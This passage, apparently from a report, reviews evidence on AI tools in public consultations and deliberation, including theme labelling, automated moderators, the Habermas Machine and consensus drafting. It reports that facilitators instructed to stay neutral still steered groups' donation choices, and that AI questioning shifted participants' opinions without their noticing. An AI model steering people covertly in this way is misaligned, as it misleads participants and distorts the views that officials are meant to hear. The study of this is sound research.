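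An F1 score averaged over answers can also hide the loss. Suppose each of the 200 comments also makes one common point, and the first labeller gets everything else right. It finds one of the two themes in each of these comments, so each gets an F1 of 2/3, but the average over all 10,000 is still 0.993. Detecting the missing theme requires a separate score for each theme.

Makinson and colleagues published enough counts to calculate this for one question in the Scottish consultation, which had 10 themes. Consult found 82% of the reviewers' labels for the five most common themes (705 of 857) and 63% for the five least common (107 of 171). For the rarest theme, it found five of 10 mentions. The evaluators used the ranking of themes to judge whether errors would affect the findings, and no theme moved more than one place. These are small numbers from a single question, but they suggest that the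 tool can miss rare views more often than common ones while the main results barely change.

The benefits evaluation's ranking test could not have detected such a loss, because it left out themes found in fewer than 5% of answers, and the neighbourhood's 200 comments make up 2%. The evaluators reasoned that small themes have less effect on the overall interpretation. That is true of a summary of common opinions, but a consultation is also meant to uncover problems that officials didn't know about, and a problem can be serious even if it affects few people. The Department for Transport notes that a more common theme doesn't necessarily deserve more influence over policy.

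Omissions were also the more frequent error in the benefits evaluation, where reviewers added 19,047 labels and removed 6,498. They marked 4.5% of answers as containing a point outside the agreed themes. The evaluators saw this as reassurance that the list had no major gaps, but that 4.5% could easily include a view held by 2% of respondents and missing from the list.

Even a perfect labeller can't apply a theme that is missing from the list. In Scotland, Consult could use the label "Other" but did so only 47 times, while reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No reason given", so Consult had recorded some people with unusual reasons as giving none. Not every "Other" marked a view missing from the list, since reviewers also used it for general negative comments or when they had overlooked an existing theme. When reviewers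 looked again, they found that the model's original long list had covered most of these points, so views were lost largely when that list was shortened, before the labelling began.

Evaluators have also checked whether the tools work less well for particular groups of people. Consult's results were almost the same for people with and without a disability. CAT showed no systematic demographic bias across three questions, although the respondents came from an online recruitment service and only 11 were aged 70 or over. However, the Department for Transport cites a 2025 study in which Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao found that language models' coding errors were related to interviewees' characteristics, though not in a consistent direction. None of these comparisons directly measures how many rare views the tools drop. A tool could work equally well for every demographic group and still miss an opinion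 held by a few people in each.

To prevent this, CAT searches separately for "golden insights", points that few respondents make but that matter for policy. In live use, CAT found 90% of the 749 golden insights on the final lists. That figure is probably too high, because reviewers started from CAT's list and read only a random sample of responses, so they could add a missed point only if they came across it in that sample. A stricter test would start with comments known to express a rare view and count how many reach the final report.

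## Moderating and questioning people during discussion

An automated moderator works during a live discussion, unlike tools that sort finished comments. It typically manages speaking turns, prompts quiet participants, flags abuse and moves the group to the next topic.

Some automated moderators follow fixed rules, such as sending a standard reminder to anyone who has been silent for three minutes. Others use a language model that reads the conversation and writes its own messages. An organiser can check fixed rules before the event, but can't know exactly what a language model will write.

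### Moderation by rules

Stanford University's online deliberation platform relies mostly on rules to moderate discussions. Researchers there built it for deliberative polls, and more than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025, usually in video groups of 8 to 15. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes the rules in detail.

Participants click a button to speak and get 45 seconds. If someone else is speaking, they join a queue that everyone can see. After 20 seconds of silence, the software prompts the whole group, and anyone who hasn't spoken for about three minutes gets a private prompt. Each topic has a time limit. If the limit is 10 minutes, the software asks the group after 9 and 10 minutes whether it is finished, and moves it on after 12. Participants can also call a vote to move on, which passes if more than half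 of those who respond, and at least two people, are in favour, so two people in a room of 12 can end a topic if the others ignore the poll.

AI has a narrower role, which is to transcribe speech, estimate how abusive each contribution is, and track which arguments the group has discussed. When the software detects possible abuse, it polls the other participants and alerts a human supervisor, who can mute or remove the speaker. The system depends on the transcripts, so an error in them could trigger a false alert or hide real abuse.

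The platform never summarises the discussion, corrects facts or expresses a view, but its rules can still affect what people discuss. Some prompts mention the least-discussed argument from a list that people approved beforehand, so the prompts never mention an argument missing from that list. The developers also had to choose between two kinds of fairness, sharing turns equally and making the queue easy to follow. In early tests, participants preferred the simple visible queue to a weighted one that shared turns slightly more equally.

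### Comparisons with human moderators

The best comparison comes from Finland, where researchers randomly assigned 671 people to meet in person with a human moderator, by video call with a human moderator, or on Stanford's platform without one. Gelauff and colleagues report that opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. They also report that a randomised study in Nepal, which used an audio-only version of the platform, mostly confirmed this result under more difficult technical conditions. In an earlier Japanese deliberative poll, participants were about as satisfied as those at a comparable in-person event, but the two events involved different people at different times.

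These results suggest that simple automated moderation can replace a human moderator without much effect on how opinions change. They don't show that the discussions were equally good, since very different conversations can produce similar average shifts. Stanford's platform also has its own queue and agenda display, so the moderator wasn't the only difference between it and the Finnish video calls. Stanford's moderator doesn't summarise or ask questions, so the results don't apply to a language model that does.

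Opinion changes in an AI-moderated deliberative poll may come from deliberating rather than from the AI, because participants also read briefing materials, question experts and listen to one another. In October 2025, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* compared 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado with control groups of 273 and 67. This comparison estimates the effect of the whole process. A Norwegian experiment instead compared two groups that discussed different topics on the platform, so differences between people who were willing to use it and people who weren't could not explain the result. To isolate the moderator's effect, researchers need groups that differ only in how they are moderated. The Finnish study came closest, and opinions shifted similarly across its groups, which suggests that deliberation caused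 the changes regardless of the moderator.

Stanford's November 2025 forum on AI agents was a field pilot with no such comparison. In it, 503 people from the United States and India discussed how companies should build and deploy agents, AI systems that act on a user's behalf. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes the samples as nationally representative and lists Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as partners. Outside academics and non-profit organisations checked the briefing materials for balance.

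Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms rather than make assumptions. The platform's records show 535 people assigned to discussion rooms, where they spent an average of 1.7 of the scheduled 2.5 hours. The lower figure of 503 probably counts only those who completed both the before and after surveys. Everyone used the same software, so the forum is evidence of what people thought after deliberating, but not of how the AI affected their views.

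### Language models in a charity experiment

Parisi, Thain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the more active type of moderator, which they call a facilitator, in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026). They had groups of three divide real donations totalling $7,200 among nine charities. They report 879 participants, recruited online, but some took part twice, so there were 846 different people.

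Each group completed three rounds, with three charities in each. Participants divided the money privately, discussed it by text for five minutes, and then divided it privately again. The researchers scored how closely the three allocations matched, with 100 meaning they were identical. Groups that agreed more had more influence on the final donations, which gave everyone a reason to compromise.

The first experiment had 204 participants and compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini, each given the same short instructions. The second had 675 participants and used only Gemini. Its groups tried three conditions in random order: no facilitator, a facilitator that summarised the discussion, and a "principles-based" facilitator that looked for problems such as uneven participation or people agreeing without giving reasons.

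| Second experiment, average per round | No facilitator | Summarising | Principles-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in agreement, in points | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Messages from participants | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Words from participants | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Words from the AI | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| Variance in messages per person | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard", out of 5 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

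Neither facilitator significantly improved agreement, but participants preferred having one. People who said the outcome mattered to them were especially unlikely to prefer having no facilitator. In the first experiment, participants preferred Gemini and GPT-5 mini to Haiku, even though agreement rose least in GPT-5 mini's groups (17.3 points, compared with 27.9 in Haiku's). That difference may be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that more popular models get better results. The two preferred models also wrote more than 80% of the words in their discussions.

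A facilitator had little room to improve agreement, because the three participants ended up with identical allocations in at least half of the unfacilitated rounds. The participants also had the same information about the charities, so the facilitator could not draw out facts that only some of them knew.

Language models have done better when there are facts to share or a correct answer to find. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), where group members started with different information, an AI facilitator raised the average number of facts shared by 2.9 compared with no facilitator, and by 2.5 compared with a human one. Sharing more facts doesn't guarantee a better decision, and Parisi and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that facilitation may not reliably improve performance. But in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 56.5% of groups with an AI facilitator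 chose the correct candidate, compared with 32.6% of groups without one. Many civic decisions, such as dividing a budget, are more like the charity task because they have no correct answer to check against.

### How a neutral facilitator changed the result

In the second charity experiment, the share of the money that participants gave to the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower with the principles-based facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising facilitator. The agreement scores could not measure these shifts, because three people can agree on 20% as completely as on 25%.

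The researchers call this steering, although both facilitators had instructions to stay neutral and introduce no ideas of their own. After reading the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggest that the AI steered groups by repeating what participants had already proposed. If three people suggest giving a charity 40%, 35% and 10%, a summary that lists all three can make the 10% look like a serious option, when the group might otherwise have ignored it.

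This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The larger shift came with the principles-based facilitator, which was designed more to ask questions than to summarise. The experiment also didn't vary whether the AI repeated people's proposals, so it can't show that repetition caused the shift.

The shift itself is harder to dismiss. The reported p-values for the Global Fund for Women were below 0.001, low enough to survive a standard correction for 18 tests, one for each pairing of nine charities and two facilitators. The correction is needed because the researchers looked for steering only as an exploratory analysis, and about one of 18 tests would normally look significant by luck. The result comes from five-minute chats between strangers, and the effect could be larger or smaller in longer discussions.

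Steering isn't always harmful. A facilitator's question might lead people to notice a good reason to change their minds. But participants can't tell whether this has happened, and they may trust the result more because they believe the facilitator is neutral.

### Why people felt included

When participants explained why they preferred a facilitator, they mentioned inclusion 196 times across the two types. One person said the summarising facilitator "made sure everyone was heard". But participants' ratings straight after each round were no higher with AI, and neither facilitator made participation noticeably more equal. The principles-based facilitator recorded uneven participation 277 times and chose to invite quieter members to speak in 251 of those cases. The variance in messages per person still fell only from 2.22 to 2.14.

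Parisi and colleagues think people felt included because the AI acknowledged them, summarised their views and replied to them directly. Someone who sees their point in a summary knows it has been noted, even if they write no more than before. People made these comments while explaining a preference, so the comments may also be partly after-the-fact justification.

The experiment was a weak test of whether AI can make participation more equal, because participation was already fairly equal without it. People in groups without a facilitator sent an average of about five messages each, with a variance of 2.22, so they typically differed from the average by only about 1.5 messages. Message counts also don't measure influence, since one sentence can settle a discussion. The results don't show whether a facilitator could help a group with one dominant speaker, but they do show that an organiser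 can't rely on participants' praise as evidence that it helped.

### Questions from deliberation.io

Deliberation.io is an open-source platform from researchers at Stanford and MIT. *DELIBERATION.IO* (Pei, Enríquez and colleagues, 2025) describes its modules, which an organiser can combine. In one, "Socratic dialogue", a language model questions participants individually about their own opinions. Other modules show how opinions are distributed or let people vote on comments.

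*Beyond argumentation* tested the questioning in two experiments with a total of 5,000 recruited participants. One compared it with writing a reflective paragraph, using AI to regulate emotions, and using AI to correct grammar. The paragraph task shows the effect of reflection without AI questions, and the grammar task shows the effect of using AI without deeper reflection. *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes*, the experiment's registered plan, also includes a group that only waits for two minutes. These comparisons isolate the effect of the AI much more clearly than a deliberative poll does.

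The questions made extreme positions on a gun regulation more moderate. In the second experiment, which covered abortion, handguns and voter identification, people with extreme views also became more moderate, donated more across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments. The effect was largest for abortion, and only part of it remained a month later.

Transcripts suggest that people changed their views because they considered other perspectives, rather than because their arguments improved. Pei and colleagues report higher "thoughtfulness" scores, but these scores include the diversity of views people considered as well as clarity, coherence and depth.

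Whether this shift is a benefit depends on the purpose. A group looking for a compromise may welcome more moderate opinions. The tool is a problem for a city that wants to know what residents think, because it changes the opinions it is supposed to collect. An extreme view can also be correct, or accurately reflect how badly a policy affects someone. Participants felt as much in control during the questioning as during the other tasks, so asking them whether they felt pressured would not reveal the shift.

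Another experiment on the platform showed people comments in random order, from most similar to their own view to most different, or the reverse. People who saw similar comments first felt better represented and more respected than people who saw a random order. An organiser could therefore improve survey results on representation just by changing the order of the comments.

### What Washington measured

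Washington, DC, tried deliberation.io in July 2025 as part of a public meeting on how the city should use AI. The city's technology office (OCTO) announced the trial in *Bowser Administration Announces First-of-Its-Kind AI Pilot Program of New Platform* (2025) and promised an analysis and a report once the pilot ended.

More than 100 residents took part, according to OCTO's November recap, *AI Public Listening Session* (2025). Their main message was that they wanted one simple way to reach all city services. That message probably came from the in-person discussions rather than the AI. The DC Government agenda lists half-hour breakout groups on using AI to improve access to services, and puts deliberation.io later, among the demonstrations. The question on the platform was how much the city should support AI innovation.

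Residents continued to answer that question online after the meeting. Four months later, StateScoop's *Washington, D.C.’s civic engagement platform is bringing residents into AI policymaking* reported that the city hadn't set an end date for the test. The platform didn't check whether users lived in Washington. Officials defended this because they also wanted to hear from commuters. An MIT researcher said most users were residents or city employees and came from all eight wards.

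The recap gives attendance, themes and quotations, but not how many people answered the AI's questions, their opinions before and after, or results from a group without AI. A later newsletter from MIT GOV/LAB, one of the developers, describes preliminary findings from the online experiments but mentions the Washington pilot without results. The pilot shows that a city can run the platform alongside a public meeting, but the evidence on how it affects opinion comes from recruited participants elsewhere.

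### Choices for an organiser

An organiser has to decide how much the moderator may say. Telling a language model to be brief is not enough. The summarising facilitator in the charity experiment was told to speak rarely and use one to three sentences, but it wrote more words than the three participants combined. A software limit on the number and length of messages would be more reliable. Stanford's approach, which uses only prepared prompts, is stricter still, but it rules out the follow-up questions that can help group members share what they know.

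Designers also have to decide whether the moderator may propose solutions. *Beyond Moderation* describes a version of deliberation.io in which AI writes consensus statements between rounds and suggests what to discuss next. Participants preferred the resulting conversations, but this gives the AI much more control over the agenda and makes it partly a mediator. Banning proposals doesn't remove the risk of steering, which remained with both charity facilitators despite such a ban. If the moderator summarises proposals, it could at least show who made each one and how many people support it, so that one person's suggestion doesn't look like a group position.

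To detect steering, organisers need the model's instructions, every message it sent, and participants' private opinions before and after the discussion, as well as the transcript. *Deliberate Lab* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) describes the software used in the charity experiments, which records calls to the model and exports transcripts and survey answers. The software also lets organisers change a facilitator's instructions during a session, so the log should show which version was in use at each moment. With these records, a reviewer can check who first proposed an option, how often the AI repeated it, and whether opinions then moved towards it.

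Even a complete log can't show what the group would have decided without the AI. Estimating this requires running some discussions without it, or choosing at random when it intervenes. Stanford's software already skips some prompts at random so that its developers can estimate the prompts' effect.

A single event will usually be too small to detect subtle steering this way. If each group tries both conditions, the number of groups needed is roughly

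*G* = (2.8 / *d*)²,

where *d* is the average difference between conditions divided by its standard deviation. This is the formula that Parisi and colleagues used to plan their test of agreement, here with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Detecting a small effect of 0.19 takes about 217 groups for one comparison, and slightly more for the two they made. An event with 12 tables could reliably detect only effects of about 0.8 or more, so organisers would need to combine records from many events to find anything smaller.

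## Drafting statements a group can endorse

An AI mediator gives people a text to accept or reject, rather than influencing how they talk as a moderator does. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues introduced Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine and tested it in experiments with recruited participants in Britain. Later projects have used other forms of AI drafting in the field, with a cross-section of Americans and with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders.

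### How the Habermas Machine works

A group, usually of five people, considers a question such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16. The participants never speak to one another. Each has five minutes to write a private opinion, and these opinions average 65 words.

A language model then drafts candidate statements from these opinions, for example 32 of them. A second model compares every statement with each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the statements. The software uses these rankings in its simulated election and passes the most successful statements on.

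The participants rank several of these statements themselves, and an election under the same rules picks a winner. They then criticise the winner in private. The machine uses their critiques, their original opinions and the winning statement to write revised statements, which the participants also rank. Finally, each person chooses between the first winner and the winning revision. The whole round takes about 15 minutes.

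Participants make the final choice, but only among the statements they see. If the second model predicts someone's preferences wrongly, the draft they would have preferred may lose the simulated election and never reach them. In 2026, Tessler and colleagues warned that such errors may be more common for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views. They suggested letting participants see and correct the predictions.

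Accurate predictions of rankings matter because the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that people endorsed. DeepMind trained the model that made these predictions on rankings from earlier sessions. The model was small and already dated in 2024, but it predicted rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model without that training. This shows that data from real groups is valuable, although today's general models may predict rankings far better than Gemini 1.5 Pro did.

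### Choosing a winner by the Schulze method

Both the simulated and the real elections use the Schulze method, which compares statements in pairs by counting how many people rank each one above the other. A statement that beats every other in these comparisons wins.

Comparing statements in pairs prevents near-duplicates from splitting the vote, which matters when a language model writes dozens of similar drafts. Suppose four people in a group of seven want to lower the voting age and three don't, and the model writes two similar statements in favour and one against. If each person voted only for their favourite, the four supporters could split two and two, and the statement against would win with three votes. In pairwise comparisons, both statements in favour beat it by four to three, so one of them wins.

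Sometimes no statement beats all the others. Suppose the seven people rank three drafts like this:

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

A beats B by 5 to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3. The Schulze method breaks this circle by also counting indirect wins, which are chains of direct wins, each as strong as its weakest link. A ranks above C because A's indirect win over C, through B, has a strength of 5, while C's direct win over A has a strength of 4. A also ranks above B, because A's direct win has a strength of 5 and B's indirect win over A, through C, has a strength of 4. A therefore wins the election, although the narrowest of the three majorities preferred C to A.

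Like a simple majority vote, the method doesn't account for how strongly people feel. A designer who cares most about the two people who put A last could choose a different rule. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) proposes building a statement piece by piece, with the aim of making the outcome as good as possible for the least satisfied person.

### What the 2024 experiments found

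The experiments had 5,734 participants in total. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. These mediators were not professionals, but they received instructions and could earn a bonus for writing the statement their group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time.

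The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the amateurs' averaged 105, but participants endorsed the machine's more strongly even after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 people rated the machine's statements as clearer and more informative, but found no significant difference in whether the statements summarised opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The machine had a modest advantage over amateurs at writing statements, but this test doesn't show how it would compare with a trained mediator.

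The researchers also measured whether groups became less divided. They subtracted the percentage of a group on the smaller side of a question from the percentage on the larger side, so a three-to-two split scores 20 and a unanimous group scores 100. In three sets of sessions with 1,692 participants, the score rose by about eight points on average. One person joining the larger side in a group of five adds 40 points, so the average gain is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions.

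Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without any mediation, and their groups did not move closer together. But these people didn't talk to one another, so the comparison can't show whether the machine reduces division more than an ordinary conversation would. Groups converged to a similar degree in rounds where the human mediator's statement had won, which suggests the procedure may matter more than the AI.

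To find out whose views the statements reflected, the researchers used software to place each text on a line between the two sides of the question, with the majority's average opinion at 0 and the minority's at 1. The first statements averaged 0.29, which matches the minority's average share of the group, 29%. The statements revised after the critiques averaged 0.36, giving the minority slightly more weight than its share.

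This is good evidence that the machine didn't simply side with the majority. However, a position on this line shows only which side a text leans towards, and a statement can lean towards the minority while leaving out the minority's main argument. Participants' own support also grew more often for the majority's position (in 29% to 32% of rounds) than for the minority's (20% to 26%).

Finally, the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that organises citizens' assemblies, recruited 200 people to mirror the UK population. The participants used the machine in three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023. Tessler and colleagues call this a virtual citizens' assembly, but it had no expert evidence or fact-finding stage. Agreement rose about as much as in the earlier sessions. Support rose from 60% to 75% for reducing the prison population and from 39% to 51% for making asylum easier to obtain.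 Opinions on Brexit didn't change.

Every group in this trial used the AI, so it may not have caused these changes. The researchers checked whether statements that leaned one way had pulled people in that direction and found no significant link. A small effect is still possible, and supposedly neutral facilitators did shift people's choices in DeepMind's later charity experiments.

No independent replication of these results appears to have been published. Low and colleagues have adapted the method for Habermolt, but that is a different test because agents take part on people's behalf. In 2026, Tessler and colleagues still considered it an open question whether people would take part in good faith when the political stakes were real.

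### Is an endorsed text an agreement?

Some critics object that participants who write alone and never answer one another aren't deliberating. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine reduces people to producing and rating opinions, and gives too much weight to agreement. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* argues that the designers built the machine to bring people together and then treated convergence as success, so the experiments can't show whether convergence was the right goal.

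Habermas also objected, saying that the researchers had misunderstood his theory, according to *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025), a blog post about an article in the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. An earlier post on the same blog, *AI system named “Habermas Machine”* (2024), disputes the researchers' claim that Habermas expected ideal discussion to produce agreement. In Habermas's view, political conflicts over interests or values often have to end in a compromise or a majority vote.

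The experiments give the critics some support. In about 60% of rounds, participants said their view had not changed. But in about 67% of rounds, they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their original opinion. So in at least a quarter of rounds, people must have preferred the group statement without reporting any change of mind. The statement may have been clearer than what they had written, or they may have been willing to accept a compromise. In either case, their endorsement isn't evidence that anyone's reasons persuaded them.

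In 2026, Tessler and colleagues described a more limited purpose for the machine. They define "common ground" as propositions that people accept for the sake of a conversation, whether or not they believe them. A statement could record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, and so set the agenda for a later vote or negotiation. They describe the machine's statements as proposals for people to criticise. They also argue that privacy frees participants from social pressure, but acknowledge that people who never meet have little chance to build trust and empathy.

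This answers the critics if a group uses the statement as a draft for further discussion, but it is less convincing if an official receives the statement as the group's conclusion. The machine is also poorly suited to recording disagreement, because it selects statements for their predicted popularity and doesn't separately score how accurately they describe a dispute.

Larger groups would make minority views harder to preserve. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of 10, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in two further stages. People could check the statements at every stage, which is an advantage over a single large summary. But a view held by one person at each table would have 100 supporters and could still be missing from all 100 of the first statements.

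### A declaration that most Americans could accept

We the People, a field pilot in the United States, shows how much a group can agree on when the statements are broad. The Napolitan Institute, founded by the pollster Scott Rasmussen, ran it with Google's Jigsaw unit for the country's 250th anniversary. The 2,409 paid participants included at least five people from each of the 435 congressional districts. A recruitment firm selected them to match the population by sex, age, race and political affiliation.

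Over about five weeks in September and October 2025, participants answered questions about freedom and equality in their own words and voted on one another's answers. They wrote more than 1.6 million words, or about 660 each. AI then generated propositions from the conversations for participants to vote on, according to Jigsaw's *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI*. In April 2026, Rasmussen presented the resulting declaration of 27 ideals. Most of the ideals had over 80% agreement, according to Power 107's *AI polling*, a news report on the launch. Rasmussen concluded that the United States is not "a 50-50 polarized nation".

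Ordinary polls find similar levels of agreement on similar ideals. Rasmussen (2025) reported that 84% of 1,000 registered voters believed the United States was founded on freedom, equality and self-governance. Ipsos (2026) found that 83% of Americans thought believing in freedom, justice and equality was important to being an American. Neither poll involved AI or deliberation. The questions differed from the declaration's, so the conversation may have created some additional agreement, but figures above 80% are not evidence that it did.

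As in Bowling Green, agreement on separate statements doesn't show what people would choose when two of them conflict. In Rasmussen's poll, 63% of voters saw a conflict between freedom and equality, and a declaration in favour of both doesn't resolve it. At the launch, an audience member asked how the participants would divide on gun control, immigration and the events of January 6. Rasmussen didn't answer her question, saying instead that participants had been surprised by how much common ground they found.

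A statement can be clear but so broad that people on both sides of a dispute could accept it. For example, people who disagree about a particular law could all agree that "The law should apply to everyone in the same way". Connor (2026) warns in *Computing consensus* that generic statements of this kind can create "illusions of consensus". Vagueness isn't necessarily the problem, since the earlier analysis of Polis data found no sign that ambiguous statements attract more agreement.

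The voting rule also kept divisive statements out. In Townhall's *A 21st Century Declaration of American Ideals* (2026), Rasmussen explains that a statement needed approval from the representatives of at least two-thirds of the districts. A statement that split the country in half would almost certainly fail. But if three out of five participants were enough to carry a district, a statement with 60% support spread evenly across the country would probably pass, so the rule doesn't explain why most ideals had over 80% agreement. Readers would also need to see the failed statements to judge how united the participants were.

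The clearest change was in the share of participants who felt heard by other Americans, which rose from 40% to 68%, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *What Do Freedom & Equality Mean to Americans Today?*. The project had no comparison group, so the conversation rather than the AI could have caused the increase.

### Common ground during a war

A field pilot with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders was a harder test, because the participants came from opposing sides of an ongoing war. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues ran it from April to July 2024 with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of peacebuilding organisations, and describe it in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025).

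Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel first held separate dialogues. Each group described its values and its "red lines", or conduct it would not accept. The organisers shared some of each group's results with the others to build trust. About 120 people then took part in a joint dialogue in Hebrew, Arabic and English.

Participants wrote short statements and voted on some of the others, and software estimated how they would have voted on the rest. It then used two measures to find statements with support across groups. One was the lowest level of agreement in any group, so a statement with 95%, 90% and 60% agreement in three groups would score 60%. The organisers defined the groups for this measure in advance, whereas Polis finds groups from voting patterns.

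A GPT-4 model combined the selected statements into a shorter list, with instructions to preserve the participants' wording. Language experts compared the list with the originals, and representatives of each side reviewed it. Everyone then voted on the final statements, with no AI estimates in the count. This vote is an important safeguard because it measures real support for the text even if the software made mistakes earlier.

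The participants approved five demands to world leaders, each with at least 90% agreement in every group, and five messages to people in the region, each with at least 84%. The message with the lowest agreement called for an end to occupation and settlement expansion, which is far more specific and contested than the ideals in the American declaration.

Participants also ranked the five demands, and one mattered much more to them than the rest. Agreement levels had been similar, with the lowest agreement in any group between 90% and 94% for every demand. To compare the rankings, the organisers gave each demand 1 point for a first place, 1/2 for a second, 1/3 for a third and so on, and averaged the results so that each group had equal weight. The call for "an immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages" scored 0.88, while the others scored between 0.27 and 0.33.

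These results don't represent Israelis and Palestinians in general, since the participants already worked for peace and chose to join. Konya and colleagues published only selected results, partly to keep anyone from using the others to cause division, so outsiders can't see how many statements failed. They also had no comparison group and call the project a case study rather than research. They acknowledge that their method may favour bland or abstract statements, which are easier to agree on than concrete ones.

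The AI's most obvious contribution was speed. Konya and colleagues estimate that the drafting took a few hours, whereas it can take months in politically sensitive talks. Machine translation also made the live joint dialogue practical, although it may have distorted some statements.

People still had to resolve the most delicate problems. One of the Israeli group's red lines was justifying the attack of 7 October 2023, and some people reviewing the results feared that the rule would prevent any discussion of the attack's causes. In a small meeting, Israeli and Palestinian facilitators and stakeholders agreed that calling the attack morally right would cross the line but explaining why it happened would not.

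### Several statements instead of one

A single statement has to suit everybody, which encourages general wording. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to avoid this by producing a set of statements, each representing an equal share of the population. If 60 of 100 people hold one broad position and two groups of 20 hold others, a set of five statements could include three for the largest group and one for each of the others.

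The method offers a mathematical guarantee called balanced justified representation. Suppose there are *n* people and *k* statements, and the method assigns each person to one statement, with about *n*/*k* people per statement. Let *uᵢ*(*a*) be person *i*'s rating of statement *a*, and let *sᵢ* be the statement assigned to that person. The guarantee is that no group of at least *n*/*k* people can find an alternative statement *a* and a rating level *t* for which

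*uᵢ*(*a*) ≥ *t* > *uᵢ*(*sᵢ*)

is true of every member. With 100 people and five statements, this means that no 20 people could all give the same alternative at least, say, a 5 while all giving their assigned statements less than 5.

To achieve this, the method first looks for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is highest. It assigns that statement to the 20 people who rate it highest, removes them from the pool, and repeats the process with everyone else. Suppose 20 people shared a complaint of this kind. When the method assigned a statement to the first of them, all 20 were still in the pool, so it could have chosen the alternative they prefer. The statement it chose must therefore have had a 20th-highest rating at least as high as the alternative's, so the first person must have rated it at least *t*, which contradicts the complaint.

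The proof assumes that a language model can always find the best possible statement and predict ratings perfectly. OpenAI's GPT-4o mispredicted ratings by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 6. The guarantee is therefore a goal for real systems, whose results still need testing on people.

Fish and colleagues ran such a test on the topic of abortion in August 2024. They recruited 100 US residents, asked them to describe their views, and used the method to produce five statements. Three were clearly in favour of abortion rights and one was against. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated all five.

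The researchers assigned 20 people to each statement so as to maximize the average rating. Of the 100 people, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". When GPT-4o instead wrote five statements from a single prompt, without the more complicated method, the figure was 78. Most of the success therefore came from offering several statements, and the method added a smaller improvement.

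The researchers also used each set of statements to look for shared complaints about the other. The largest group with a complaint about the method's statements had five people, and the largest with a complaint about GPT-4o's had nine. Both were well below the 20 needed to break the guarantee. But this check covered only five alternatives for each set, so a statement that nobody had written could still have revealed a larger group.

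The 84% figure means that most people could find a statement close to their own view among statements that contradicted one another, not that 84% agreed with a single text. The statements are useful for showing an official how opinion is divided, but somebody still has to decide what the law should be.

For high-stakes uses, Fish and colleagues suggest letting participants vote on one another's statements as well as the AI's. The organiser would adopt the AI's set only if no participant's statement revealed a large enough group with a shared complaint.

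## Using AI inside citizens' assemblies

Members of a citizens' assembly usually talk face to face and write their own recommendations. Organisers who bring in AI have mostly used it to transcribe, translate and summarise the discussion. Many other uses are still only ideas. McKinney, for example, lists eleven potential uses of AI in an assembly.

| Stage | Reported from a real assembly | Proposal or prototype |
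|---|---|---|
| Learning | Prompts that help members reflect after an expert's talk; AI-generated portraits of invented people | Choosing which of the members' questions go to experts |
| Discussion | Transcription and translation | Simulating people who are absent; mapping how arguments relate |
| Recommendations | Summaries of each table's discussion, which members correct | Reminding members of ideas they have dropped |
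| Afterwards | Tracing ideas through transcripts | Giving officials the reasons behind each recommendation |

### From the lottery to a first summary

Software helps with the lottery, but it doesn't use language models. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) notes that computer science research on assemblies has mainly focused on algorithms for choosing members. Choosing them fairly is hard because quotas give volunteers unequal chances. Suppose 300 people volunteer for 40 seats, 200 of them with a degree and 100 without, and the organisers need 20 from each group. A volunteer with a degree has a 10% chance of a seat, and one without has a 20% chance. Further quotas for age, gender and neighbourhood can widen these gaps, and a good algorithm keeps the gaps as small as the quotas allow.

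Members then have to learn about the topic, often from long information packs. Chwalisz and colleagues say that people with more time and education are more likely to read these. They also say that practitioners are experimenting with AI to produce materials in other formats, such as podcasts and videos. Chwalisz and colleagues want human experts to keep control of the evidence. They don't cite an assembly that measured whether members learned more this way.

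AI-generated material can also mislead. At a 2023 European Citizens' Panel on studying and training abroad, members described the groups that the policy should help, and the organisers used the image generator DALL-E to make realistic portraits of invented people from those groups. Several portraits showed women of colour, who were mostly missing from the panel.

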